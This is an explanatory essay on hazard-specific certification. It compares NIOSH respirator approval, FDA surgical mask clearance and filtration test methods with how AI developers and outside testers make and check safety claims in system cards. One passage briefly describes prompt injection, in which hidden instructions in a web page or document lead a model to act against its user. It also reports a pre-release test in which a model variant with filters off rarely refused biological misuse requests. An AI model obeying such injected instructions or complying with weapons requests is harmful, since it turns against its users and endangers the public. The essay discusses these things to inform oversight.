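# Hazard-specific certification: what respirator approvals and surgical mask labels show about certifying AI safety claims

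## What a respirator approval, a surgical mask label and an AI safety claim each promise

Hazard-specific certification means vouching for a product against a defined danger, based on a fixed test and within stated limits of use. A long-standing example is the approval of respirators, devices that protect the wearer from inhaling a hazardous atmosphere. In the United States, a federal institute decides which models employers may rely on and for which kinds of hazard. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish roughly similar claims, for instance that a given model cannot give a certain kind of help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. To judge whether anyone could certify such a claim the way the institute approves a respirator, it helps to know what the approval covers and why a surgical mask, which can look much the same, does not have one.

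### Two devices and three agencies

Most respirators seal to the face, so inhaled air passes through the filter instead of around its edge. A surgical mask fits loosely and is meant to catch droplets that the wearer breathes or coughs out, and to block splashes of blood and other fluids. When the wearer inhales, some air enters unfiltered through the gaps at the sides, however good the filter material is.

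Three federal bodies divide the oversight of these products. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) approves respirators. It runs its own tests on a model, reviews the maker's quality control, and decides whether the model meets a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 84. According to NIOSH's *Respiratory Protection Resources* (2026), the institute also keeps a public list of every approved model, and it monitors approved respirators and investigates possible problems after they reach the market.

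The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical masks because they are medical devices. It clears a mask for sale after reviewing data from the maker. The label on a cleared mask therefore means that the FDA has accepted the mask for medical purposes, but the FDA has not found that the mask will keep an airborne hazard out of the wearer's lungs.

The third body, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), writes and enforces workplace rules. Wherever workers need respiratory protection, it requires employers to use NIOSH-approved devices and run a respiratory protection program. *Respiratory Protection* (1999), a fact sheet from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists the program's required parts as medical screening, training, fit testing, maintenance and periodic review. CDC, the public health agency to which NIOSH belongs, only makes recommendations.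 A hospital that gave its nurses surgical masks for work with infectious tuberculosis patients would be going against CDC's advice and breaking OSHA's rule.

### Why hospitals turned to respirators

Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, mainly of the lungs. A patient with active disease releases droplets when coughing, speaking or sneezing. Large droplets fall quickly. Small ones dry out in the air and leave particles, called droplet nuclei, that are light enough to drift around a room. CDC put the infectious ones at about 1 to 5 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) across. A nurse on the far side of the room can therefore inhale them without any splash or contact.

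Tuberculosis declined in the United States for most of the twentieth century, but cases rose again between 1985 and 1992, and outbreaks occurred in hospitals. Some health care workers caught the disease, and a few died. Some strains resisted the usual antibiotics, which made an infection on the job much more serious than before.

Hospitals relied first on finding infectious patients quickly, isolating them and treating them. They also used ventilation and ultraviolet light to clean the air. CDC judged that these measures might not be enough in isolation rooms, ambulances, and rooms where staff carry out procedures that make patients cough, so it wanted staff there to wear respirators as well.

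The evidence for that last step was thinner than the rules might suggest. CDC acknowledged that nobody had determined how well respirators protect health care workers from tuberculosis. Nobody knew the smallest infectious dose or how many particles with live bacteria a patient gives off, and nobody could accurately measure the concentration of infectious particles in a room. CDC had data on respirators from hospitals that had ended their outbreaks, but those hospitals had also introduced the other controls, so we can't tell how much the respirators contributed.

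CDC therefore could not set a target such as "nine in ten infections prevented". Instead, it set criteria for how well the filter must catch small particles and how closely the facepiece must fit. When NIOSH approves a respirator, it similarly vouches for how the device performs under test conditions and how its maker builds it. Approval does not establish how many infections the device will prevent on a particular ward, which also depends on many other factors.

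### What NIOSH said about surgical masks

*TB Respiratory Protection Program In Health Care Facilities* (1999), NIOSH's guide for the people who run such programs in hospitals, says studies had shown that surgical masks "will not provide adequate protection in filtering out the TB ...". It also makes a separate point about categories, that surgical masks are not respirators and *therefore* have no NIOSH certification and do not satisfy OSHA's requirements.

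It's easy to run these together and come away thinking that NIOSH put surgical masks through a tuberculosis test and refused them a certificate. No such test exists. NIOSH does not certify respirators against tuberculosis by name either; the familiar N95 earns its approval on a general test with fine particles. Surgical masks simply fall outside the class of product that NIOSH approves. (A bicycle has no car inspection sticker, but nobody concludes that it failed the inspection.)

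This distinction changes what a buyer can infer from a missing approval. A product may lack approval because it performs badly, because its maker never applied, or because its maker designed it for another job, and the buyer can't tell which from the absence alone. For surgical masks and tuberculosis, the studies are the reason to think that the wearer is at risk. The missing certificate determines only whether an employer may count the mask as respiratory protection. Some products belong to both categories, such as the "surgical N95", a respirator that has NIOSH approval and also meets the requirements for a surgical mask.

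An approval also has limits, and NIOSH pointed to one in the same guide. It wrote that the tuberculosis program does not replace the program a hospital needs for other regulated hazards, such as formaldehyde and ethylene oxide. Pathology laboratories preserve tissue with formaldehyde, and hospitals sterilize instruments with ethylene oxide. Both are inhaled as gases, which pass through a particle filter. A technician who walked from the isolation ward to the pathology laboratory in the same N95 would still be wearing an approved, properly fitted respirator, but it would give no protection against the formaldehyde.

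### Masks for patients, respirators for staff

A surgical mask does a different job from a respirator, and the CDC fact sheet that calls for respirators on staff also calls for surgical masks on patients. Anyone with known or suspected tuberculosis should wear a surgical mask when outside an isolation room, because the mask stops respiratory secretions from getting into the air. The patient doesn't need a respirator. CDC wanted respirators on the people who have to avoid inhaling the bacteria, including visitors who enter the isolation room.

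Some respirators have an exhalation valve, which opens when the wearer breathes out and makes them more comfortable. Such a respirator can be adequate for a nurse at the bedside, but CDC said that tuberculosis patients should never wear one, because the valve lets droplet nuclei out into the room. For a surgeon operating on a patient who may have infectious tuberculosis, CDC advised a respirator without a valve, because it has to protect the open wound from the surgeon's breath as well as the surgeon from the patient's bacteria.

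Whether a mask works against tuberculosis depends on who is wearing it and whom it is meant to protect.

### A safety claim from an AI developer

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system will not cause, or help to cause, a specified harm. Developers usually make such claims in a system card, a technical report published alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of its Claude model, includes an example. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level of capability it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the next level, at which a model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *novel* weapons.

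This is much narrower than "our model is safe", or even "our model is safe with respect to biological weapons". Anthropic denies that the model can give one sort of dangerous help but admits that it can give another. For the second sort, it relies on safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges. Fable and Mythos are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable is on general release and blocks certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for customers Anthropic has vetted. A claim about what users can get out of Fable may therefore well be false of Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version.

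Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, repeats the denial in nearly the same form, and the company reached the same conclusion about version 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for that version, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed its conclusion. For respirators, by contrast, the pass mark is public before testing. An N95 filter has to stop at least 95 percent of the test particles, which is where the number in its name comes from.

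OpenAI, like Anthropic, sorts its claims by hazard. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (roughly, a model's ability to speed up the development of further AI). According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI placed both versions of the model, Astra and Sol, at "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached "High" for self-improvement. Unlike a higher number on a respirator filter, which means better protection, a higher rating here means a more dangerous capability and so a greater need for safeguards.

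Direction also matters for AI systems. When Anthropic blocks a request about weapons, it is protecting the public from the user. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them while working for the user, who is generally the one needing protection. Results in one direction are a poor guide to results in the other. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection, but the same model gave undesirable answers to harmful one-off requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Harm could also come from the model's own conduct. Anthropic assessed that risk separately, and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

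### Statement, test, audit, certificate

All the claims so far come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. It also brought in outside evaluators, and one of them, the research group METR, reported findings consistent with the company's view that its model poses a low risk in automating AI research. But Anthropic chose the thresholds, weighed the evidence and drew the conclusion. The system card is therefore a developer's statement. It may be careful, candid and correct, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

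In a third-party test, an outside organization does some of the measuring instead of the developer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organization tested OpenAI's model for biological misuse during the three weeks before release. OpenAI offered advice on how to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio controlled its own methods. It found that an early variant, with the external biology filters switched off, rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a variant that refused all of them. The variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The testing was useful and probably left the released model with a stronger second line of defense. SecureBio reported its findings on one hazard but did not approve the model, and the decision to release it stayed with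 OpenAI.

An audit instead checks whether an organization does what a law, a standard or its own policy requires. An auditor of an AI company might check that the company ran every test its safety policy calls for and that its records support its published conclusions. A company with a very dangerous model could pass such an audit if it had followed its rules and described the danger accurately.

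A certificate is a decision by a body independent of the maker, issued on that body's authority, that a named model of a product meets a requirement made public in advance. NIOSH approval is a strong certificate in this sense because the institute does its own testing and can act when an approved model later proves defective. FDA clearance is also an official decision about a product, but it relies more on the maker's data.

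Respirator approvals show that a certifier can sometimes vouch for protection against a threat it hasn't tested. NIOSH tests N95 filters with salt particles of about the size that filters catch least well. Physics gives good reason to expect that the filters will also catch the larger particles that carry the tuberculosis bacterium, which is how the N95 came to be acceptable for tuberculosis wards. It is harder to say when, if ever, testing an AI system against one threat would give someone comparably good reason to vouch for it against another.

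## Naming the hazard: listed gases and one worst-case test for particles

NIOSH's approval regulation, 42 CFR Part 84, lets a test against one type of particle count for many others, but mostly doesn't allow this for gases. NIOSH approves a respirator that removes ammonia for ammonia, up to a stated concentration, while an N95's approval doesn't list specific dusts or germs. The rules differ because the two kinds of device clean the air differently.

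### Gases, one name at a time

Respirators for gases and vapors usually have a chemical cartridge filled with a porous material called a sorbent. Gas molecules stick to the sorbent or react with it as air passes through. The usual sorbent for vapors from solvents such as acetone and toluene is activated charcoal.

*Chemical Cartridge Respirators*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, names each type of cartridge respirator after what it removes. It gives the highest concentration, in parts per million (ppm), at which a worker may use each type, though some of these limits are now out of date. It also sets a bench test for the cartridge.

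| Cartridge type | Maximum use concentration (ppm) | Gas in the bench test (ppm) | Minimum life in the test (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ammonia | 300 | Ammonia (1,000) | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | Chlorine (500) | 35 |
| Hydrogen chloride | 50 | Hydrogen chloride (500) | 50 |
| Methylamine | 100 | Methylamine (1,000) | 25 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 50 | Sulfur dioxide (500) | 30 |
| Organic vapor | 1,000 | Carbon tetrachloride (1,000) | 50 |

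(A further type, for vinyl chloride, has a limit of 10 ppm but no row in the regulation's table of bench tests.)

In the ammonia test, NIOSH passes air containing 1,000 ppm of ammonia through the cartridge and times how long it takes for the air leaving it to reach 50 ppm. It tests three cartridges as they arrive from the maker and four more after dry or humid air has flowed through them.

Once a sorbent is nearly full, gas starts to come through. A wearer who can smell the gas at a harmless level has a chance to leave and change the cartridge. The regulation therefore bars cartridges for gases with "poor warning properties", meaning those that people can't smell or feel early enough, unless a federal workplace or mine safety standard permits the use for a specific gas. It also bars them for gases that react with the sorbent and give off a lot of heat. Gases can be added to the list only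 one at a time. A maker who wants approval for an unlisted gas can apply to NIOSH, which considers the danger to the wearer and any experience from the field.

The "organic vapor" approval covers a whole family of chemicals with one limit and one test. The test vapor, carbon tetrachloride, isn't the hardest of them to catch, and some others can be much harder. In *Organic Vapor (OV) Respirator Cartridge and Canister Testing Against Methylene Chloride*, Moyer and Peterson (1993) tested commercial cartridges at NIOSH against methylene chloride, a common industrial solvent, at the concentration and airflow of the approval test. That test requires a cartridge to last 50 minutes before 5 ppm of carbon tetrachloride gets through. Methylene chloride reached the same level in about 12 minutes with one maker's cartridges and 22 minutes with another's, and faster still in humid air. It evaporates easily,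 so charcoal holds it only weakly. It also has poor warning properties, which was one of NIOSH's reasons for advising against using cartridges for it. Moyer and Peterson warned that results with carbon tetrachloride are of little use for predicting how a cartridge will perform against other vapors.

Estimates in OSHA's *Respiratory Protection eTool*, an online guide for employers, suggest that NIOSH could not fix this by testing with the worst vapor instead, because which of two vapors is worse can depend on the concentration. OSHA used a mathematical model to estimate cartridge lives for about 120 chemicals. At 1,000 ppm, a pair of cartridges should last 61 minutes against carbon tetrachloride and 30 against acetone. At 50 ppm the figures are 677 and 118 minutes, so the cartridges go from lasting about half as long against acetone to about a sixth as long. Nonane, a petroleum solvent, gets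 through sooner than carbon tetrachloride at 1,000 ppm but later at 50 ppm. OSHA also suggests halving the estimate once relative humidity reaches 65 percent, and it warns that in a mixture a strongly held vapor can push a weakly held one off the charcoal.

So the vapors have no fixed order from easiest to hardest. And if NIOSH tested with one that charcoal barely holds, cartridges that protect painters well against toluene would fail. It makes more sense to name the gas in each approval.

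### Particles, by test result

US rules once sorted particle respirators by substance too. The older regulation, 30 CFR Part 11, had separate classes for dusts and mists; dusts, fumes and mists; paint spray; and pesticides. NIOSH's *Respiratory Protective Devices* (1995), the final rule that created the present system, abolished those classes and ended the certification of filters for particular particles. Buyers no longer needed to know the size of the particles in their workplace.

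The nine new classes combine three levels of filter efficiency with three levels of oil resistance. The efficiency levels are 95 percent, 99 percent and "100", which means 99.97 percent. N filters are only for air without oil droplets, while R and P filters can also be used where oil is present.

The Code of Federal Regulations describes the N95 procedure in a section titled *Filter efficiency level determination test*. NIOSH takes 20 filters out of their packaging and leaves them for 25 hours at 38 °C and 85 percent relative humidity, because moisture can weaken a filter. It then seals them in a gas-tight container and must test them within 10 hours. Technicians mount each filter on a fixture the way it sits on the respirator. If the filter can't be separated from the facepiece, they block the exhalation valve so that a leak there won't affect the result.

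Next they send a fine salt aerosol through the filter at 85 liters a minute, roughly the breathing rate of someone doing hard physical work. The salt particles have a count median diameter of 0.075 micrometer, meaning that half of them are smaller than that. Technicians first neutralize the aerosol, reducing the charge on the particles to a natural equilibrium, because strongly charged particles stick to fibers more readily and would make the filter look better than it is.

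The test runs until the filter's efficiency has reached its lowest point or 200 milligrams of salt have hit the filter. At the highest concentration the regulation allows, a cubic meter of air carries that much salt and takes about 12 minutes to pass through the filter. An instrument records the efficiency throughout, and the lowest reading counts. All 20 filters must stay at or above 95 percent.

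A pass on all 20 filters is limited evidence about the production line. Even if the sample were random, the result would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 14 percent, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. The sample isn't random, because the maker supplies it. NIOSH first proposed testing 30 filters and applying a statistical criterion meant to give 95 percent confidence that 95 percent of the maker's filters would pass. It dropped this plan after commenters pointed out, among other things, that such samples don't support much inference about later production. The maker is responsible, through its quality control, for keeping later filters as good as the first ones.

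### The hardest particle to catch

A respirator filter is a mat of fine fibers, and the gaps between the fibers are much wider than most of the particles it stops. The filter catches a particle when the particle touches a fiber and sticks, which can happen in several ways.

*Impaction* catches heavy particles. Air flows around a fiber, but a particle with enough inertia can't turn as sharply and hits the fiber. Inertia depends on mass, which grows with the cube of the diameter. According to *Electrocharged facepiece respirator fabrics using common materials* (2020), impaction matters from about 1 micrometer upward.

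*Interception* occurs when a particle following the air passes closer to a fiber than the particle's own radius, and so touches it. This needs no inertia, and larger particles touch more often. Air speed does not affect this mechanism, as *Modelling the filtration efficiency of a woven fabric* (2021) explains.

*Diffusion* catches the smallest particles, those below about 0.1 micrometer. Collisions with air molecules make them zigzag, so they hit fibers they would otherwise have passed. Faster air weakens this effect because the particles spend less time in the filter.

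*Electrostatic attraction* comes from a lasting charge on the fibers of most N95 filters. *How effective are face coverings in reducing transmission of COVID-19?* (2020) reports that the charge improves capture of particles between 0.1 and 1 micrometer, where the other mechanisms are weakest. The charge also lets a maker reach 95 percent filtration with fewer fibers, which makes the respirator easier to breathe through.

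As particles get larger, diffusion weakens while impaction and interception strengthen. Particles of an intermediate size, called the most penetrating particle size, are too large to diffuse much and too small to have much inertia. The filter catches both smaller and larger particles better.

A single test at the worst-case size can cover particles of every size. Let E(d) be the share of particles of diameter d that a filter catches, and let d* be the diameter at which E is lowest. If E(d*) is at least 95 percent, then E(d) is at least 95 percent for every d, including 1 micrometer, the smallest size that CDC gave for the droplet nuclei that carry tuberculosis, so nobody has to test the filter against the bacterium itself.

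The weak point is the assumption that the test uses d*. NIOSH put the most penetrating size at 0.3 micrometer and described its test aerosol as having that size, while the regulation specifies 0.075 micrometer. Both figures describe the same salt. The regulation's figure is the median by count, and the median by mass is much higher because a few large particles hold most of the mass. With the widest spread of sizes that the regulation allows, and a lognormal distribution, the median by mass is 0.075 × exp(3 × (ln 1.86)²), or about 0.24 micrometer. Salt is a little over twice as dense as water, so a particle of that size moves through air like a water droplet of somewhat more than 0.3 micrometer.

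For filters with charged fibers, though, efficiency seems to be lowest at a smaller particle size, around 0.05 micrometer according to *From Bench to Breath* (2025), a study of reused respirators and masks. In *Manikin-based performance evaluation of N95 filtering-facepiece respirators challenged with nanoparticles*, as many as nine in ten N95s let through more than 5 percent of nanoparticles at the official airflow. The official test can miss this because its instrument measures scattered light, and the smallest particles scatter very little. So NIOSH went too far when it wrote in 1995 that the test would give the lowest efficiency "obtainable for any size aerosol".

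This matters for a hazard made up of particles around 0.05 micrometer. It matters much less for tuberculosis, because a test near the worst case is enough when the hazard's particles are far from the worst-case size. The argument only requires that the filter catch a 1-micrometer particle at least as well as it catches the test salt. Impaction and interception are both stronger at 1 micrometer than at any size in the bulk of the salt aerosol, and measured efficiency rises steeply toward 1 micrometer.

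### What the step from salt to bacteria assumes

The physics covers only part of what a nurse relies on. The inference also assumes the following:

- The filter catches a bacterium as it would any other particle. Size, shape, density and charge affect whether it hits a fiber, and being alive gives it no way around one.
- The infectious particles are not much smaller than CDC supposed. CDC admitted that nobody had properly measured their sizes. The bacterium itself is only 0.3 to 0.6 micrometer wide, though 1 to 4 long, so a bare one might behave like a particle of less than 1 micrometer. This would be a serious problem for a test at exactly 1 micrometer. It is a small one for a test with much finer salt.
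- The wearer doesn't draw air through the filter faster than the test does. CDC thought that 50 liters a minute was about the most a health care worker would reach. Slower air reduces impaction, but it gives diffusion and electric charge more time to work.
- The fibers keep their charge. Oil can mask it, and it also fades with time. The N95 test covers a heavy load of salt but no oil.
- The air actually goes through the filter. If 10 percent of it leaks in around the edge, a 95 percent filter lets the wearer inhale 14.5 percent of the particles outside (10 percent through the leak, plus a twentieth of the other 90). A perfect filter would reduce that only to 10 percent. Halving the leak and keeping the old filter would do slightly better, at 9.75.

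The leak is the assumption most likely to fail, and the filter test was never meant to check it.

### How the N95 reached tuberculosis wards

NIOSH's initial recommendation was much more demanding. In its 1992 guidelines, it advised hospitals to give every potentially exposed worker a powered respirator, which uses a fan to move air through a high-efficiency filter. Workers were to wear it whenever a patient with confirmed or possible infectious tuberculosis was present.

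Two years later, CDC's *Guidelines for Preventing the Transmission of Mycobacterium Tuberculosis in Health-Care Facilities, 1994* set out what any respirator had to do, rather than choosing a type of device. An unused filter had to catch at least 95 percent of particles 1 micrometer in size, at airflows of up to 50 liters a minute. The respirator had to be one that could be reliably fit tested to get leakage down to 10 percent or less. It also had to fit different faces, which usually meant coming in at least three sizes, and let wearers check the seal each time they put it on.

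CDC based its test on the disease, matching the particle size to the droplet nuclei that spread it and the airflow to the breathing of health care workers. NIOSH instead based its salt test on the particle size that filters stop least well, so the same test can also be used for respirators worn in a foundry.

In 1994, respirators with high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters were the only certified class of air-purifying respirator that met all of CDC's criteria. CDC expected that a few of the existing dust, fume and mist respirators were also good enough to qualify as N95s under the new rule, but a hospital couldn't tell which ones from the old class name.

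NIOSH published its proposal for the new rule in May 1994. It received 303 comments, 222 of which represented health care workers or facilities. Some commenters interested in tuberculosis wanted NIOSH to test respirators with biological aerosols. NIOSH refused: "It is not necessary to subject filter respirators to a bioaerosol". It based its argument on the most penetrating particle size.

Commenters also disagreed about the pass mark. Many suggested a class at 90 percent, which would have let more existing products qualify, while others wanted every filter above 99 percent. NIOSH kept 95 percent as the minimum. It reasoned that the filter is the part of a respirator program that a regulator can control best, because nobody can guarantee that workers will wear their respirators properly. A minimum above 99 percent would have raised costs and made breathing harder.

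The rule took effect on July 10, 1995. In it, NIOSH acknowledged that it had not developed the requirements specifically for biological agents. Even so, all nine new classes exceeded CDC's filter criterion. An N95 has to reach the same 95 percent efficiency that CDC asked for, but with finer particles, faster air and a more heavily loaded filter. In *42 CFR Part 84* (1995), an article for infection control specialists, NIOSH's director, Rosenstock, announced the change and wrote that she expected several of the new classes to be cheaper than HEPA respirators. Hospitals could now meet CDC's advice with a disposable N95 if it fitted the wearer.

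Researchers later tested N95s on bacteria. In *Performance of N95 Respirators*, Qian, Willeke and colleagues (1998) sealed respirators from three makers to a model head to prevent leaks at the edge, then tested them with salt and latex beads. At the most penetrating size they could measure, the filters caught between 95 and about 96 percent of particles. Their instruments didn't register particles smaller than 0.1 micrometer, so they would have missed any lower efficiency there. Above 0.75 micrometer, all three makers' filters caught at least 99.5 percent.

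They then tested one maker's respirator with two harmless rod-shaped bacteria that resemble the tuberculosis bacterium. In the air these behaved like particles of about 0.8 and 1.2 micrometers. The filter caught at least 99.5 percent of both, as expected from the curve for salt and latex. This is good evidence that a filter treats bacteria like other particles of their size, although they tested only one model, with new filters, and used stand-ins for the tuberculosis bacterium. It also suggests that NIOSH lost little by leaving bacteria out of the official test.

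Qian and colleagues used the same curve to estimate protection against hazards they hadn't tested. They took published particle sizes from three workplaces and calculated how much of the mass would get through the filter, again assuming no leaks at the face. They estimated 1.8 percent for welding fume, 0.65 percent for fine wood dust and 0.02 percent for particles from a metal foundry.

### Listing hazards or bounding a class

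For ammonia, the certifier uses what can be called listing, which means testing against a named hazard and certifying for that hazard. For particles, the certifier uses bounding, which means testing against the hardest member of a class, or something close to it, and relying on an argument for the rest. The great advantage of bounding is that it can cover a hazard nobody knew about at the time of the test. When a new airborne germ appears, we already have good reason to expect an N95 filter to catch it, as long as the particles that carry it are not too close to the size the filter catches least well.

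But one worst-case test can cover a whole class of hazards only if they can be ranked by difficulty and a usable product can still pass at the hard end. Particle size provides that ranking for filters. Nothing provides one for vapors and charcoal, and it's far from obvious that anything does for the ways people might misuse an AI system. Treating the organic vapor test as a worst case would be dangerous, because a buyer who took "organic vapor" to mean every organic vapor might use a cartridge against methylene chloride and get about 12 minutes of protection.

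Particle filters are affected by more than particle size, so NIOSH also had to decide how to account for oil. Some commenters on the 1994 proposal wanted it to test every filter with dioctyl phthalate, an oil that severely degrades charged fibers, until the efficiency stopped falling. That would have come closer to a worst case, and they argued that workers needed it because nothing warns them when a filter loses its charge. Others replied that most workplaces have no such aerosol and that the proposed tests were already many times harsher than real conditions. Workers never exposed to oil would have to give up cheaper filters that were easier to breathe through.

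NIOSH settled on the three series. It tests N filters with salt, R filters with the oil up to the 200 milligram load, and P filters with the oil until their efficiency stops falling. The only thing the buyer still has to know about the hazard is whether the air contains oil. An N95 is suitable for a tuberculosis ward, where the air normally has no oil in it, but a machinist working in oil mist needs an R or a P.

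## Choosing the test: why a surgical mask scores high on one test and low on another

An N95 usually filters better than a surgical mask, even though a maker can truthfully print "99% bacterial filtration" on a box of surgical masks and an N95 has to stop only 95 percent of the particles in NIOSH's test. The two numbers aren't comparable because laboratories test the products with particles of different sizes and electric charges, and at different air speeds, all of which affect the score.

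### The tests for medical masks

In the bacterial filtration test, technicians spray droplets of about 3 micrometers containing *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common skin bacterium. They draw the droplets through the mask material and compare the number of bacteria that get through with the number from a run without the mask.

Some laboratories also report a "viral filtration efficiency". Oppmann, Wenderoth and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Simple Model Setup Using Spray‐Drying Principles and Fluorescent Silica Nanoparticles* that the procedure is the same as for bacteria except for the microbe. The virus also travels in droplets of about 3 micrometers, so the test is about as demanding as the bacterial one, even though viruses are far smaller than bacteria.

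US laboratories long tested filtration of fine particles with latex beads 0.1 micrometer across. An optical counter counts the individual beads in front of and behind the filter. Spraying the beads from a nebulizer gives them a strong charge, and the FDA's guidance recommended not neutralizing it. NIOSH, by contrast, requires laboratories to neutralize the salt aerosol in its respirator test.

| | Bacterial test | Latex test | NIOSH salt test |
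| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particle size (micrometers) | About 3 | 0.1 | 0.075 (median by count) |
| Charge | Not neutralized | Usually not neutralized | Neutralized |
| Airflow | 28.3 liters a minute | 0.5 to 25 cm a second, usually 5 | 85 liters a minute, or roughly 5 to 10 cm a second |

The speeds in the table are face velocities, meaning the airflow divided by the area of filter it passes through. They come from *Systematic experimental comparison of particle filtration efficiency test methods for commercial respirators* (Corbin, Smallwood and colleagues, 2021), a study at Canada's National Research Council that varied the test conditions one at a time.

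### How size, charge and air speed change the score

A 3-micrometer droplet is far larger than the size that filters catch least well, and its inertia carries it into the fibers. In *Surgical mask filter and fit performance*, Oberg and Brosseau (2008) measured the effect of size by sending latex beads of three sizes through nine masks at the same low airflow. One dental mask let through 15 percent of the beads of about 0.9 micrometers, 4 percent of the 2-micrometer beads and 0.6 percent of the 3.1-micrometer beads. A laboratory that used only the largest beads could report an efficiency above 99 percent for that mask.

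The latex test is easier than NIOSH's salt test mainly because of charge and air speed, not particle size. Corbin and colleagues judged that latex beads of 0.1 micrometer are, if anything, slightly harder to catch than NIOSH's salt, because the salt test measures mass and the larger grains hold most of it. In practice, though, the beads clump together, and optical counters detect the clumps more easily than single beads, so the effective size may be larger than the nominal one.

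Like N95s, medical masks often contain charged fibers, so charge on the test particles raises their scores too. A neutralized aerosol still contains charged particles. At a size of 0.1 micrometer, about 35 percent of particles have no charge, 25 percent have one positive charge, 25 percent have one negative charge, and the rest have more than one. Corbin and colleagues found that the filter's efficiency rose when they removed the neutralizer and fell to its lowest value when they instead removed every charged particle.

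Nobody seems to have measured the charge on droplets from a cough. Corbin and colleagues thought these droplets might well start out charged and then lose the excess to ions in the air. If so, a test with charged particles might be realistic for someone right in front of the patient but too lenient for someone across the room. They preferred the neutralized test because it is more cautious. It is also easier to reproduce, since nebulizers differ in how much charge they leave on the particles.

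Slower air also raises the score for fine particles, which filters catch largely by diffusion. Corbin and colleagues tested two medical masks with latex beads at speeds from about 2.5 to 23 centimeters a second, all within the range that the latex standard allowed. As the speed rose, one mask's efficiency fell from 95 to about 75 percent, and the other's from 92 to 63 percent. A basic medical mask needed 95 percent at the time, so a laboratory could have passed or failed the first mask by choosing the speed. For droplets of several micrometers, the effect disappears or reverses, because faster air drives them harder into the fibers.

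Corbin and colleagues estimated that leaving the charge on the particles and using slower air could each raise the measured efficiency by about 10 percent compared with NIOSH's method.

### The same products on every test

In the 2010s NIOSH considered adding the FDA's mask tests to its respirator approval. Nobody had published a comparison of the methods, so Rengasamy, Shaffer and colleagues ran one, reported in *A comparison of facemask and respirator filtration test methods* (2017). They tested nine N95 models (including three surgical N95s) and three ordinary surgical mask models, using five samples of each model with every method.

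On NIOSH's salt test, the N95s caught between 98.15 and 99.68 percent of the aerosol, and the surgical masks caught between 54.72 and 88.40 percent. On the bacterial, viral and latex tests, all the products scored close to 100 percent, and the surgical masks did not differ significantly from the N95s.

The gap looks even larger when measured by how much gets through, which is what matters to the wearer. The surgical masks let through 12 to 45 percent of the salt, and the N95s 0.3 to 1.9 percent. The surgical masks therefore let through about 6 to 140 times as much, depending on which models are compared.

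Rengasamy, Shaffer and colleagues concluded that the FDA's tests would add nothing to respirator approval. This seems right, because a filter that passes the salt test will almost certainly pass the FDA's tests too. Passing the FDA's tests gives little evidence of how well a filter will do on the salt test.

Three surgical models is a small sample, but Oberg and Brosseau had found much the same with nine masks. The makers of four of them reported a bacterial efficiency of at least 99 percent. On a short version of NIOSH's salt test, these four caught 96, 94, 90 and 68 percent of the salt. Another mask, sold for dental use, had a reported bacterial efficiency of 95 percent but caught only 23 percent of the salt. The best of the nine would have met the N95's pass mark on this short test, but a buyer could not have used the bacterial scores to find the good filters.

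Bacterial scores are sometimes lower than particle scores. In *Comparison of bacterial filtration efficiency vs. particle filtration efficiency*, Whyte and colleagues (2022) tested four non-medical masks with the European bacterial method and a French particle method. All four scored lower on the bacterial test, by 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points. Several tests are called "particle filtration efficiency," so a score with that label could come from any of them.

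### Converting a latex score to a salt score

With enough masks, one can estimate how latex and salt scores relate on average. *Particle filtration efficiency measured using sodium chloride and polystyrene latex sphere test* (Sipkens, Corbin and colleagues, 2022) analyzes quality control data on 5,820 medical masks from 582 production lots, all from one unnamed manufacturer. The laboratory tested five masks from each lot with neutralized salt and five with charged latex. Both tests used the same air speed, 10 centimeters a second, so speed can't account for the difference between the scores.

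Let P be the penetration, the share of particles that gets through, written as a fraction. The relation that Sipkens and colleagues found is

P(latex) = 0.0667 × P(salt)^0.828

The formula predicts that a mask that catches 95 percent of the salt (a penetration of 0.05) catches about 99.4 percent of the latex (a penetration of about 0.0056). A mask that catches 98 percent of the latex catches only about 77 percent of the salt. A mask that catches 95 percent of the latex, the old pass mark for the lowest grade, would catch about 30 percent of the salt. This last figure is a rough extrapolation, because all the masks in the data were candidates for the highest grade.

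The formula describes an average, and individual results scattered widely around it. Some of the scatter arose because each test loads the mask with particles, so the laboratory had to use a different mask for each. Sipkens and colleagues also suspected that the charge on the latex beads varied from day to day. They warned that the relation could change if the filter material or the charge on its fibers were different. Using the formula to approve a mask that nobody had tested with salt would be unwise.

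The US standard for medical masks replaced its latex test with a salt test much like NIOSH's in 2023, according to *ASTM F2100-26*, a history of the standard by the testing company Nelson Labs. The same materials scored lower on the new test, so the committee lowered the pass marks from 95 to 80 percent for the lowest grade and from 98 to 85 percent for the two higher ones. Since July 2025, the FDA has accepted only the salt method for fine particles, according to Nelson Labs' *ASTM F2100 Medical Face Mask Standard Now Measures Filtration Efficiency*.

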